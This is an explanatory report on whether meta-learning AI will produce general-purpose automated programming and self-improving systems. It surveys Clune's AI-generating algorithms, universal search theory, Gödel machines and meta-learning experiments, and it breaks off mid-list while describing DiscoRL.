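# Whether AI that learns to learn will lead to general-purpose automated programming

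## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Automatic programming means having a machine produce software from a description of what the software should do. One forecast is that researchers will build AI systems that can learn any task, including learning itself, and that these systems will then write every kind of software, including their own. This forecast is a chain of claims, some much better supported than others, and much of the disagreement over it comes from people using the same words for different things.

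### Learning, and learning to learn

Most software consists of instructions that a person wrote. In machine learning, a person writes a procedure that adjusts a program's internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples, and nobody writes down the rule the program ends up following. The program is now usually a neural network, a very long chain of simple arithmetic whose adjustable numbers are called weights. The standard procedure is gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates what small change to each weight would reduce the error and then makes that change. A language model is a large neural network that engineers first train to predict text and then usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems.

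Learning to learn, or meta-learning, means training a system on many tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. A child who can tell dogs, cats and horses apart needs only one or two looks to learn what a zebra is, because the child already has a sense of which features of an animal matter. *Towards learning-to-learn* (Lansdell and Kording, 2018) describes the same effect in neural networks. A network that can identify one species retrains quickly on another because its detectors for eyes and noses carry over. The slow process that shapes the learner over many tasks is called the outer loop, and the fast process by which that learner picks up a single task is called the inner loop.

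In *AI-GAs* (2019), the computer scientist Jeff Clune sorts meta-learning systems into roughly two families that differ in their inner loop. In one, the inner loop is ordinary gradient descent, and the outer loop only finds starting weights from which gradient descent reaches a good solution in few steps. In the other, the weights stay fixed while the network works on a task, and the learning happens in the network's changing internal activity. Language models do something that looks a lot like this when they pick up a task from examples or instructions in the input, with their weights unchanged. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model loses what it learned this way once the input is gone. Continual learning, which is harder, means that a system goes on learning during use and keeps what it learned without losing earlier skills.

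Lansdell and Kording also distinguish two kinds of learning to learn, which matters for any claim about learning "any task". A system can learn a more efficient way of adjusting its weights even if its training tasks are unrelated. The kind in the zebra example works only if the tasks share structure, so there is no particular reason to expect a learner that has become very quick at learning about animals to be quick at learning tax law.

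### Terms from programming

Program synthesis means producing a program automatically from a specification, from examples of inputs and outputs, or from a description. Even short programs are too numerous to try one by one, so a system needs a way to choose which ones to try. A trained model's learned prior is the set of probabilities it assigns to candidate programs before trying any of them.

A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files, run commands and react to the results. The scaffold is the ordinary code around the model that gives it tools, memory and a working procedure. Programs are convenient to train on because a computer can run them against tests and record a success or a failure with no person involved. Researchers call a training signal that a machine can compute a verifiable reward.

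### The argument in four steps

1. Components that machines learn replace components that people design by hand.
2. The same will happen to the learning algorithms themselves.
3. A sufficiently general learner can learn to program.
4. The learner is itself software, so it can rewrite itself.

Clune's paper is the fullest statement of steps 1 and 2. His main example is computer vision. In the early decades researchers tried to program vision by hand, with poor results. They then designed features by hand, such as edges and textures, and left a learning algorithm to work out how best to use them. From about 2012 they had enough data and computing power to let a network learn the features too. This performed better and carried over more easily to new vision tasks. Clune sees the same sequence in speech recognition and translation, and the beginnings of it in the design of the networks themselves.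 When he wrote, the best result on ImageNet, a highly competitive test of image classification, came from a network whose layout a search algorithm had found.

The evidence for step 1 is the field's record, which is good, but the step also requires the pattern to continue. Most of the famous cases involved plenty of data and a clear score to improve, so they are a weaker guide to areas that lack either.

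Step 2 extends the pattern by analogy. Lansdell and Kording argue that learned solutions beat hand-written ones, yet people still choose the learning rule by hand, typically gradient descent, and there is no reason to think that people are especially good at choosing it. For the step to be true, learning algorithms much better than the hand-made ones must exist, and an outer loop must be able to find them with a practical amount of computation. The analogy supports only the first condition. Clune acknowledges that meta-learning takes a lot of computation, because it means training over a whole distribution of tasks, often while calculating how each weight affects an entire run of learning. This limits how complex and how long the tasks can be. Only training experiments can settle how far the required computation can be reduced.

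### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

Clune contrasts two ways to build general AI, by which he means roughly AI at least as smart as humans. On the "manual path", researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence separately and then work out how to combine them. He lists more than fifty candidate blocks and calls the list very partial. The blocks interact in ways that are hard to predict. Clune suspects that combining them would take something like an Apollo program, and that a research culture of small teams publishing a few papers a year is badly suited to such an effort.

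The alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, which would learn the building blocks instead. It rests on three pillars:

- learned architectures, where a search process decides how the network is wired;
- learned learning algorithms, which is meta-learning in the sense given above;
- generated environments, where the system also produces the tasks that the learner trains on, in an order that suits what the learner can already do.

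Clune considers generated environments the hardest and least studied of the three pillars. They are needed because meta-learning shifts the researcher's work from designing learning algorithms to designing tasks, and the tasks limit how general the learner can become. Agents that train against copies of themselves have become very strong at Go, but he points out that no amount of Go will teach an agent to drive or write poetry. Rewarding general intelligence directly does not help either. Selecting bacteria by IQ score, for example, would provide no signal, because the test can't measure intelligence much below a child's. Clune prefers an open-ended process that keeps generating new challenges and solutions to them, in the expectation that general intelligence will eventually emerge as the solution to some of them. Researchers have since run experiments on all three pillars, mostly on a small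 scale.

Clune's second argument is from evolution. Darwinian selection, an unintelligent process, started with simple replicators and eventually produced the human mind. An algorithm that generates general intelligence is therefore possible, and Clune says this is the only approach we can be certain works. This existence proof is hard to fault, but evolution used what Clune calls unfathomable amounts of computation, and he considers it an open question whether anyone can abstract its key ingredients into something that runs on affordable hardware. The proof also covers only part of the four-step argument. Evolution has produced learners that can learn to program, but none that rewrites its own learning machinery, unless one counts the humans who are now trying to build a system that does.

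Clune thinks the AI-generating path will more likely than not reach general AI first, because it can use whatever computing power becomes available and small teams can start on it without waiting for all the building blocks. But he attaches "high uncertainty" to this and says either path could get there first. He also expects the manual path to produce more useful systems in the near to middle term, just as hand-designed features produced better vision systems until 2012. Early successes for hand-designed AI are therefore not evidence against his view, which makes it hard to test in the short term.

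### From general learner to programmer to self-improver

Clune's argument is not about programming, so step 3 has to be added to it. If "sufficiently general" means as capable as a person, the step is true almost by definition, because people learn to program. The version worth debating is about less capable learners. For it to hold, they must be able to learn programming from what is available (existing code, documentation, and the results of running programs), and their skill on problems with checkable answers must carry over to the many software jobs where no test captures what the customer wanted. Theorems about universal search help establish what is possible in principle. The other questions need evidence from training experiments with language models, benchmarks, and observation of what happens when people use machine-written software.

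The modern form of step 4 is older than that of the other three steps. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) reasoned that designing machines is a human intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed humans in all such activities could design still better machines. The general idea is now called recursive self-improvement, a process in which an AI system improves the means by which it, or its successor, is improved. Clune, in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, now uses "AI-generating algorithms" and "self-improving AI" interchangeably. They were not quite the same in 2019, when the outer loop improved the learner, whereas in step 4 the learner takes over the outer loop's job.

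The phrase "it can rewrite itself" is also ambiguous, because a system built on a language model has at least three layers. The scaffold is ordinary code, which a coding agent can edit like any other code. The training code is too, but a change there takes effect only after somebody retrains the model, which is slow and very expensive for a large model. The weights are billions of numbers that no one wrote and that no one can edit line by line like a program. So an experiment in which an agent improves its own scaffold supports step 4 only in a narrow sense, and provides little evidence about the other two layers.

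In the *Der Spiegel* article *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, Schlak (2026) reports that, as of this summer, no AI could make a complete, improved copy of itself, though AI systems had improved small parts of their own software, including snippets that control how fast a model trains. Zitong Yang, whose Stanford doctorate was on self-improving AI, gave Schlak two reasons for doubt. Humans still decide which part of the code the AI should work on, and the AI is not good enough at judging its own results. If a system cannot tell whether its latest change was an improvement, the self-improvement loop may stop after one round. I think this is the right point to question, because everything in step 4 depends on the system being able to judge its own changes.

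Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design from more than twenty years ago, avoids the problem in theory by changing its code only after proving that the change is an improvement. In practice, such proofs are very hard to find. Evidence about real systems has to come from experiments with agents that rewrite their own code, and from AI companies' records of how much of their own development they have automated.

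### What "general-purpose" requires

A claim that machines will program needs a bar, and the bar has a habit of moving. Rich and Waters (1992), in *Approaches to Automatic Programming*, a report from Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories, recall that in the 1950s "automatic programming" was a fair name for assemblers and compilers, the tools that translate a programmer's text into machine code. By 1992 nobody would have used the term for either. What people had in mind by then was something Rich and Waters call the "cocktail party" description. A user who knows only the application writes a brief requirement, and the system returns an efficient program. Such a system has three features:

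- it is end-user oriented, so the person asking need not know programming;
- it is general purpose, working as well in one domain as in another;
- it is fully automatic, with no human assistance.

In this report, general-purpose automated programming means writing software from a statement of need, in any domain, with no human programmer.

Rich and Waters thought the combination of all three features was a myth. Every approach of their day kept two and gave up the third. Very high-level languages did not serve end users, program generators worked only in narrow fields, and programming assistants were not fully automatic. The last trade-off remains. Schlak reports Anthropic's statement that AI writes more than 80 percent of the company's code, but adds that developers have to check it line by line, which makes the AI a very powerful assistant under the 1992 scheme.

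Language models have greatly weakened two of their objections. One was that a system serving end users in every field would have to be an expert in every field, and they saw no sign that AI was close to this. The other was that conversation in natural language was far beyond the AI of the time. A third objection, that a requirement can never be complete, does not depend on how good the machine is. Someone who asks for the software of a cash machine will mention the card, the password and the amount, but leave out the screen layouts, the response times, the protection against fraud inside the bank and what should happen when the connection fails. Users often find out what they want only when they see a first version, and then they change their minds. If this is right, even a perfect automatic programmer would spend much of its time in conversation with its customer, who would be doing something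 similar to programming, though a human programmer would not necessarily be needed.

### FizzBuzz and the pocket calculator

The answer depends heavily on definitions, as a 2014 exchange in the comments on *Will AGI surprise the world?*, a LessWrong forum post, shows. One commenter wrote that it was completely unrealistic to expect a machine to write code at the level of a human programmer within two to five years, and that twenty years looked like the bare minimum. Another, who was working on a design for general AI, called this a strawman. He argued that machine learning already was automatic programming, because the computer writes its own classification programs and writes them better than any human could, though they don't look like human code.

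The sceptic answered that his pocket calculator computes cosines faster than Newton could, but that this doesn't make it better at mathematics than Newton. He proposed testing whether the system could write FizzBuzz from a specification in English. FizzBuzz is a beginner's exercise in counting upward, but saying "Fizz" for multiples of three, "Buzz" for multiples of five and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both. The designer thought this was the wrong test, because a general AI might grow up like an alien and learn human language only late. The designer considered an AI general if it could *become* good at a task, given suitable inputs and enough processing power, even if it wasn't good at the task yet.

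The sceptic defined automatic programming by how well a system does the jobs people give to programmers, and the designer defined it by the capacity to learn. On the designer's definition, automatic programming had already happened in 2014, so the forecast is true but not very interesting. The sceptic's definition, which is close to the one in Rich and Waters, is better for judging the forecast, because the forecast could turn out to be false under it. The sceptic also wrote, in a point relevant to step 4, that representing code is trivial and the hard problem is getting a machine to reason about it. He noted that the programming language LISP had long let programs treat their own code as data and had not led to general AI.

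Language models can now easily write FizzBuzz from an English sentence. They started from an enormous quantity of human language and got to programming from there, which is the reverse of the order the designer expected.

### The route and the outcome

There are therefore two claims, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the other. The route claim is that learning to learn will produce automated programming. The outcome claim is that automated programming will arrive, by whatever route. Clune allows that the manual path could win, in which case the outcome claim would be true and the route claim false. Recursive Superintelligence, the company he has since co-founded, makes a strong version of the route claim. The company said in its launch announcement, quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, that the "fastest path to superintelligence"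 is through AI that recursively improves itself using open-ended algorithms.

Today's language models are hard to classify in these terms. People designed their architecture, chose gradient descent to train them, and wrote much of the text they were trained on, which all belongs to the manual path. Yet the models also learn new tasks in context, an ability no one programmed by hand. If in-context learning is the inner loop of a learner that ordinary training happened to produce, then the progress of coding agents supports the route claim. If the models mostly draw on code they have already seen, that progress supports only the claim about the outcome. Programming benchmarks can help distinguish between these readings only if their tasks require the model to learn something new on the spot.

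## What theory proves about universal learners and self-rewriting programs

Mathematicians developed theories of universal learners decades before anyone had a language model. In these theories, general learning and programming are almost the same problem because both involve searching through possible programs. Learning a pattern means finding a program that produces it, and writing software means finding one that meets a requirement.

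### Solomonoff induction

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to predict the next digit in a string of zeros and ones. He treated every possible explanation of the string as a program that prints it, and gave short programs more weight than long ones. The string 010101 might come from a program that repeats "01" forever, or from one that prints "01" three times and then only ones. Both fit the digits so far, but the second needs extra instructions to change its behaviour, so it gets less weight.

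In the notation of *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025), the weight of a string x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−l(p))

where the sum runs over every program p whose output begins with x, and l(p) is the length of p in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's contribution. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, an introductory guide, has a more intuitive reading, in which M(x) is the probability that a computer prints x when someone feeds it a random program. To get the probability that the next digit is a 1, one adds a 1 to the string and divides the weight of the longer string by the weight of the original.

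Sterkenburg (2026) proves in *Solomonoff Induction* that mixing predictors in this way limits how much worse the mixture can do than any predictor in it. If a predictor has a starting weight of 2^(−40), the mixture's total logarithmic loss exceeds that predictor's by at most 40 bits, on any string of any length. So a mixture over all computable predictors would eventually do about as well as the best of them on any data.

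Nobody can compute M(x), because doing so requires knowing which programs will eventually print x, and no general method can tell a slow program from one that is stuck forever. This is Alan Turing's halting problem, which *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) identifies as the source of the difficulty. One can approximate M(x) from below, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes, by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−l(p)) each time one of them prints x. The estimate only rises, but there is no way to know how far below M(x) it still is. Predictions are harder to approximate, because each is a ratio of two such sums, and Sterkenburg points out that a later approximation of a ratio can be less accurate than an earlier one.

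A cleverer method would not solve the problem, because for any predictor that runs on a real computer, a program can generate a string that the predictor will never learn. At each step, the program runs the predictor and outputs a digit to which the predictor gives a probability of 50% or less. The argument goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, and Sterkenburg concludes from it that there can be no universal prediction method.

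The forecast that AI will learn "any task" therefore can't be literally true of any machine. I wouldn't make too much of this, because the string in the proof is designed to defeat one particular predictor, and real programming tasks aren't designed that way. But generality comes in degrees, so anyone who claims a system is general should explain which tasks it covers.

### Levin's universal search

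Solomonoff's formula ignores how long programs take to run. Leonid Levin's universal search, published in 1973, takes running time into account and gives an actual procedure for finding a program. It works on any problem for which a computer can check a proposed answer:

1. Set a small time budget T.
2. Run every program for its share of the budget, where a program of l bits gets the fraction 2^(−l) of T. Programs whose share is less than one step have to wait.
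3. Check the outputs, and stop if one of them solves the problem.
4. Otherwise double T and start again.

A stuck program can't block the search, because its share of the budget runs out. A program p that needs t(p) steps finishes once its share reaches t(p), which happens when the budget T is about 2^l(p) × t(p). The whole search takes roughly that many steps too, since the restarts increase the total by only a small constant factor.

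For example, suppose the shortest program that solves a problem is 40 bits long and runs for 1,000 steps. There are about 1.1 trillion strings of 40 bits, so the search takes about 1.1 × 10^15 steps, or about 13 days on a computer that does a billion steps a second. If the program is instead 400 bits long, which is fifty characters of ordinary text or about one line of code, the same computer needs more than 10^114 seconds, while the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old.

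Faster hardware hardly helps find longer programs. In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Schmidhuber estimates that a computer with the mass of the sun, running at the physical limits of computation, might find, within a minute, a 200-bit program that runs for 10^20 steps. He expects finding a 300-bit program of the same kind to remain infeasible for centuries.

Levin's search nevertheless counts as optimal in computer science, because it is slower than the best possible program for a given type of problem by only a constant factor. That factor, 2^l(p), does not depend on the size of the problem, and the usual notation for running times omits such factors. Levin joked that "only math nerds would consider 2^500 finite", since a factor that large would make the search impractical.

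### What a learned prior changes

The shares need not depend on length. The search can give each program p a share P(p) based on how promising it looks, and finding p then takes time of about t(p)/P(p). Levin's original version sets P(p) to 2^(−l(p)), a sensible choice for someone who knows nothing about the problem. A trained model's learned prior can be much better. If a model gives the right program a probability of 1%, the search needs about 100 tries on average, whether the program is 40 bits long or 40,000. It can take longer, since 100 independent tries succeed only about 63% of the time. Today such a prior usually comes from a language model.

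*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) extends Levin's result from ordinary programs to probabilistic systems, including language models that reason step by step. It also shows that training can speed up a solver by a factor of at most 2^I, where I is the number of bits of information that the training data and the solution share. Each shared bit can therefore halve the search time. To raise a 400-bit program from its starting probability of 2^(−400) to 1%, the training data must contain about 393 bits of information about it. That is plausible for a program made largely of familiar parts. Training does not speed up the search for a program that resembles nothing in the training data.

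The tries also need a time limit. Achille and Soatto show that if a solver draws programs at random and runs each one to the end, the expected running time can be infinite even if every program eventually stops, because some unlikely programs take so long that they dominate the average. A good solver has to divide its time among several candidate programs, as Levin's search does. In practice, a language model therefore needs a search procedure around it, and part of a coding system's performance may come from the ordinary code that runs the search.

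Universal search is directly linked to learning to learn because a learning algorithm is itself a program, so the search can look for a better solver first and then use it on the task. Achille and Soatto note that finding the solver this way increases the running time by only a constant factor, but the factor is too large in practice unless learning from earlier tasks reduces it. I think this is the best theoretical argument for the route claim, because practical program search needs a good prior and experience with many related tasks is an obvious source of one. However, the formula is the same wherever the prior comes from, and human experts can also supply it, for example by designing a programming language in which useful programs are short.

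A solver with unlimited computing power that can check its answers doesn't have to learn, because it can try every possible answer. Achille and Soatto call systems that approach this limit "savants" and argue that researchers should measure success per unit of computing time. By that standard, a high test score from a system that makes thousands of attempts per problem is weak evidence that it has learned to program.

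All of this assumes that the system can recognise the right answer. Programming comes close to meeting this condition where good automatic tests exist. But the search stops at the first program that passes the check, which may not be the program the customer wanted. For something like Rich and Waters's cash machine, nobody could write the full check in advance. Achille and Soatto say that their setting is narrow and that most real problems also involve learning what counts as a good answer, which their theorems don't cover.

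### The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver

Levin's search starts from scratch on every problem. Schmidhuber designed the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, or OOPS, to work through a sequence of problems and reuse what it finds. When a program solves a problem, OOPS stores it permanently and never changes it. On the next problem, OOPS spends half its time on programs that add code to the end of the most recent successful one. It spends the other half on fresh programs, which have to solve all the problems so far if the aim is one program for the whole sequence. New programs can call the stored ones, or copy them and edit the copies.

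A program can also change the search while OOPS is still writing it. OOPS builds each program one instruction at a time and runs the first instructions before it has chosen the rest. Those first instructions can raise or lower the probabilities of the ones that might follow. They can therefore improve the search for the rest of the program, so OOPS needs no separate mechanism for learning to learn.

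OOPS is nearly optimal among searchers that start with the same probabilities over programs, but it can still be slow if those probabilities are bad. If a program with probability P would solve the current task in k steps, OOPS needs at most about 8k/P steps, apart from some hardware overhead. The factor of 8 comes from three doublings: OOPS splits its time between old and fresh programs, the right time limit is unknown in advance, and OOPS has to clean up the memory after each failed program.

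Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 30 discs takes more than a billion moves, but a short recursive program (one that calls itself on smaller versions of the problem) can generate it. At first OOPS failed to get beyond three discs within a week on a personal computer. Schmidhuber then trained it on an easier task that also has a recursive solution, printing n ones followed by n twos. OOPS solved this for every n up to 30 in about 0.3 days. After two to three more days, it found a ten-instruction program that solves the Hanoi puzzle for any number of discs. The first three instructions of this program raised the probabilities of the instructions in the earlier solution, which made the search about 1,000 times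 faster.

This is real learning to learn, and it produces a program, but the program is very small and OOPS had a lot of help. Schmidhuber provided instructions for moving a disc and swapping the roles of the pegs, raised the probabilities of the instructions he expected to be useful, and chose the practice task himself. OOPS can't invent a series of easier tasks that leads up to a hard one, and he notes that a badly chosen series can take longer than the hard task alone. Clune's third pillar, in which the system generates its own tasks, is meant to fill this gap.

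The run also shows how much the result depends on the tests. Up to n = 5, OOPS repeatedly lengthened a program to pass the next test, but that program did not work for larger n. Finding a general program did not become faster than this until n = 6. With five tests instead of thirty, the search would have stopped at the earlier program, which passed all five but was wrong.

### The Gödel machine

OOPS can change the probabilities it searches with, but its overall procedure is fixed. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) removes this restriction. A Gödel machine starts with one program that works on its tasks and another, running alongside it, that searches for proofs that changing the software would improve it. The machine can rewrite any part of either program, including the part that searches for proofs. It can even rewrite its utility function, the formula that defines its goal, but only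 if it first proves that the change is better according to the old formula. The only things it can't change are a few areas of memory that the hardware controls, such as the clock and the incoming data.

To prove anything about itself, the machine needs axioms, which are statements it takes as given. They describe how the hardware works, what resources each operation uses, the initial software, what is known about the environment and what counts as success. Before changing its software, the machine must prove that switching now has a higher expected utility than continuing with the old version. Some of these proofs could be easy. For example, if a rewrite takes a second and doubles the speed of a routine the machine will use for years, the machine can prove the rewrite is worthwhile without calculating its exact utility.

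Schmidhuber calls such a change "globally optimal" in a technical sense. Carrying on with the old software includes continuing to search for better changes, so the proof also shows that waiting for one is not worth it. The result depends on the axioms (which must be consistent), the utility function and how the machine initially searches for proofs. It doesn't guarantee that the new software is the best possible, or that the machine will ever find a change it can prove useful. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine may have to pass up real improvements.

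Sheng and Padmanabhan wrote in *Self-Programming Artificial Intelligence Using Code-Generating Language Models* (2022) that nobody had yet implemented a fully self-programming design of this sort under real computing constraints. One reason is that the machine's initial proof search is a form of Levin's search, with the same huge constant factor, and until it finds a first proof the machine is no better than the software it started with. Schmidhuber left open which theorems to supply at the start so that the machine doesn't have to prove them.

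The axioms are probably the bigger obstacle. A proof that a change will make a system better at writing software needs a formal description of the software people will ask for and of what will satisfy them. If the system contains a large neural network, the proof also has to cover how billions of weights behave on unseen inputs. Engineers usually test such a change instead, and later self-rewriting systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine do the same. Sheng and Padmanabhan had their model propose eight edits to its own code, trained each version briefly and kept the one with the lowest error. Testing makes the idea practical but gives up the guarantee, since a change that does well in tests can still turn out to be harmful.

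### No free lunch

People sometimes cite the "no free lunch" theorems as proof that a universal problem solver is impossible. According to these theorems, all methods do equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely. For example, there are 256 possible rules that give a yes or no answer to each of eight questions. After a learner has seen seven of the answers, two rules still fit, and they disagree about the eighth. If all 256 rules were equally likely to begin with, no learner can predict the eighth answer better than a coin flip.

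The standard reply, which Schmidhuber makes, is that the theorems assume a uniform distribution over a finite set of problems, whereas real tasks tend to be closely related. Teachers set exercises that build on each other, and engineers try to improve on the last design. The reply seems right to me, and it is especially strong for software, where programmers constantly reuse the same libraries, file formats and design patterns.

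An important part of the objection still holds. According to Sterkenburg, every learning algorithm needs restrictive assumptions, which help it in some circumstances and make it fail in others. Levin's search avoids failure on problems whose solutions can be checked, but only by running for an astronomically long time. So the theorems don't rule out a machine that can write nearly all the software people want, but such a machine must assume something about what people want.

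### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no program can correctly determine, for every program it is given, whether that program sorts every list correctly. The same is true of any other yes-or-no question about what programs compute, unless the answer is the same for all programs. This is a problem for any scheme that depends on recognising the right program, because no checker can do so correctly in every case.

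However, the theorem applies only to a checker that must handle every program. People can still prove that a particular sorting program works, and they have done so many times. A system that writes its own code can also stick to programs that are easy to verify, or search for a program together with a proof that it is correct, because checking a finished proof is mechanical. Marcus Hutter's variant of universal search uses such proofs. It reduces the constant factor to below 5, but it adds a fixed amount of time for the proof search, which may be enormous.

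Schmidhuber also notes that Rice's theorem is about behaviour over infinitely many inputs, while a real machine faces only a limited number of events in its lifetime. He adds that the theorem's limits apply to human programmers too. That is a good answer to the claim that the theorem gives humans a permanent advantage, but it doesn't show that machines can match the informal judgement people use when a proof is out of reach.

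### Baxter's bound

If a learner needs a good bias, it is natural to ask how many tasks it must see to acquire one. Jonathan Baxter gave an answer in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000). In his model, tasks come at random from a fixed source, and the learner can choose between many possible biases, each of which limits the solutions it will consider. It sees n tasks, with some examples of each, and picks a bias that works well on them. Baxter proved that, given enough examples per task, the chosen bias will probably work about as well on new tasks from the same source if n is at least on the order of

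(1/ε²) × log(C/δ)

where ε is the error one is willing to accept, δ is the acceptable risk that the guarantee fails, and C measures how many substantially different biases the learner can choose from. Halving the acceptable error takes about four times as many tasks. Choosing from a much larger set of biases costs surprisingly little, because C appears inside a logarithm, so squaring it only about doubles the number of tasks.

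This is encouraging for learning to learn, because a learner can start with few built-in assumptions and acquire better ones from a manageable number of tasks. The bound gives a sufficient number of tasks, so a learner may need fewer. But the guarantee covers only new tasks from the same source, not a change from animals to tax law, or from common web applications to the control software of an unusual machine. And if none of the available biases suits the tasks, seeing more tasks won't help.

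### Possibility and dates

None of these theorems rules out general-purpose automated programming in any sense that matters to customers, and universal search shows that a machine can in principle find any program whose correctness it can check. But we can't tell from the theorems when this will become practical. The search time t(p)/P(p) might be a few seconds or far longer than the age of the universe, depending on how much probability a trained model assigns to the right program. We have to measure that probability, and it probably varies widely between kinds of software.

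## Experiments in which learning algorithms are themselves learned

Step 2 of the argument requires that much better learning algorithms exist and that an outer loop can find them at an affordable cost. Researchers have been testing both conditions for about 25 years, mostly with small networks that sort images or play video games. In every experiment, people designed part of the system's learning process themselves, though how much they designed varies a lot.

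### Early experiments

In 2001 Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one input to the next, to act as a learning algorithm. The network received examples one at a time, along with information about its errors. After training, it improved on new tasks without changing its weights, as do the meta-learners in the second of Clune's two families.

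Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It*, explain why recurrent networks trained to learn tend not to generalise. A network with 100 neurons stores what it learns about a task in about 100 numbers, but stores the learning algorithm in about 10,000 weights. With that many weights, the network often stores solutions to the training tasks instead of a general method.

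Other early systems learned a smaller part of the process. MAML, which Chelsea Finn and colleagues published in 2017, learns only a network's starting weights. Neural architecture search, the source of the ImageNet record that Clune cites, learns how to wire a network. Both leave the training to gradient descent. AutoML-Zero (2020), by Esteban Real and colleagues at Google, went much further, using an evolutionary search to assemble learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations. The search rediscovered backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how each weight contributes to the error. People still had to choose the operations and the tasks, and the search mostly recovered what researchers already knew.

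### Variable shared meta-learning

Kirsch and Schmidhuber wanted a learning algorithm defined by few numbers but with a large memory. They replaced each weight in an ordinary network with a tiny recurrent network. These tiny networks share one set of weights, but each has its own internal state. About 2,400 shared weights define the learning algorithm, and about 257,200 state values hold what it has learned. The shared weights leave little room for solutions to particular tasks, so the outer loop has to find a more general algorithm.

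The tiny networks pass messages forwards, towards the answer, and backwards, from the error. Kirsch and Schmidhuber designed this layout and the error signal by hand. The outer loop, also designed by people, was an evolutionary method that tries random changes to the shared numbers and moves towards the ones that work better. The system itself learned how each tiny network should react to a message and change its state.

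They first checked that the design could express a known algorithm by training it to imitate backpropagation. The imitation reached 90% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, and 80% on Fashion MNIST, which has images of clothing in the same format. Real gradient descent still did better.

They then used the outer loop to find an algorithm from scratch, training only on MNIST. This algorithm learned new digits faster than gradient descent did from the same stream of images. It also worked on Fashion MNIST, which was not used in training, while a recurrent network of the 2001 type heavily overfitted to the digits. In further tests, versions trained on several image datasets learned non-image tasks, such as classifying whether a list of numbers sums to more or less than zero.

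The learned algorithm also works differently from gradient descent. Kirsch and Schmidhuber showed it two examples of each digit in a row. It usually got the first wrong and then classified the second correctly with high confidence, whereas gradient descent was still making many mistakes after all 20 images.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to gradient descent, which had to learn from each image once, as it came. Gradient descent normally goes through a large dataset many times in batches, and Kirsch and Schmidhuber acknowledge that their algorithm does not yet match its performance when used that way. Their algorithm learns faster at first but tends to stop improving too early and finishes with worse results, on problems that were already easy.

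### From memorising to learning

*Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It* gets its generality from a special architecture. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022), Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues tried to get generality from the training tasks instead. They used a plain transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, without building in anything about how to learn.

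"General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers" needed more tasks than were readily available, so it created new ones from MNIST. Each task mixes the pixels of every image in the same random way and shuffles the labels, so that a scrambled 3 might have the label 7. The transformer reads a sequence of images with their labels and predicts the label of the next image. Gradient descent adjusts its weights during meta-training, but on a new task the weights stay fixed and the transformer learns only from the examples in its context.

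What the network learns depends on the number of training tasks:

- With few tasks, it memorises them. It does well on them immediately, and seeing more examples doesn't help.
- With more tasks, it uses the examples to work out which of the familiar tasks it is facing. It improves as examples arrive, but only on tasks from its training.
- With many tasks, at least 8,192 in these experiments, it improves on tasks it has never seen, including ones made from other datasets.

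The network must also be large enough. The change probably occurs because memorising becomes harder with every added task, while a general method of learning works for any number of tasks.

The table gives the accuracy on the 100th image after the learner has seen 99, rounded to whole percentages. Guessing would score about 10%. All the meta-learners trained only on transformed MNIST digits.

| Learner | Digits | Clothing | Japanese characters | Photographs | House numbers |
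|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirsch and Schmidhuber's shared networks | 79 | 68 | 55 | 24 | 17 |
| Plain transformer | 74 | 62 | 53 | 19 | 15 |
| Gradient descent | 70 | 51 | 38 | 15 | 10 |
| MAML | 54 | 48 | 36 | 17 | 11 |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 25 | 28 | 18 | 12 | 11 |

The transformer performs nearly as well as the specially designed system and better than gradient descent, which again sees each image once. On clothing, it does as well as a transformer that was meta-trained on clothing. This is better than Baxter's bound guarantees, since the bound covers only new tasks from the same source. But random mixing removes most of the differences between a picture of a shoe and a picture of the digit 3, so the two sources are more alike than they seem.

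The right-hand columns show that generality reduces accuracy. A learner with no prior knowledge of photographs classifies only 19% of colour photographs correctly after 99 examples. Kirsch and colleagues then passed the photographs through a network pretrained on ImageNet and fed its output to a transformer that was still meta-trained only on digits. Accuracy rose to about 45%. The learning method was of the same kind, so most of the gain must come from prior knowledge of what photographs look like. This fits the theory of program search, in which a good learned prior helps more than a clever search method.

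Two other findings matter for larger systems. The amount of memory available to a network during a task predicted its learning ability better than its number of weights did. Training also often stalled for a long time, around 35,000 steps in one case, before the network suddenly began to learn how to learn. Adding tasks made the stall longer. Keeping the labels unshuffled in part of each training batch removed the stall, apparently because the network could memorise something easy first.

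### Learned rules for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives rewards, and an update rule uses that experience to change the agent's network. Researchers have designed these rules by hand for decades. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) reports that an entire update rule learned from toy environments carried over to Atari video games with "non-trivial performance".

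The much stronger successor, DiscoRL, appeared in *Nature* in 2025. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, the project page from Google DeepMind, describe how it works:

1. Many agents each play their own game. Besides choosing actions, every agent outputs a set of extra predictions with no meaning fixed in advance.
2. A second network, the meta-network, reads the agents' experience and sets targets for their actions and predictions. At first its weights are random, so the targets are useless.
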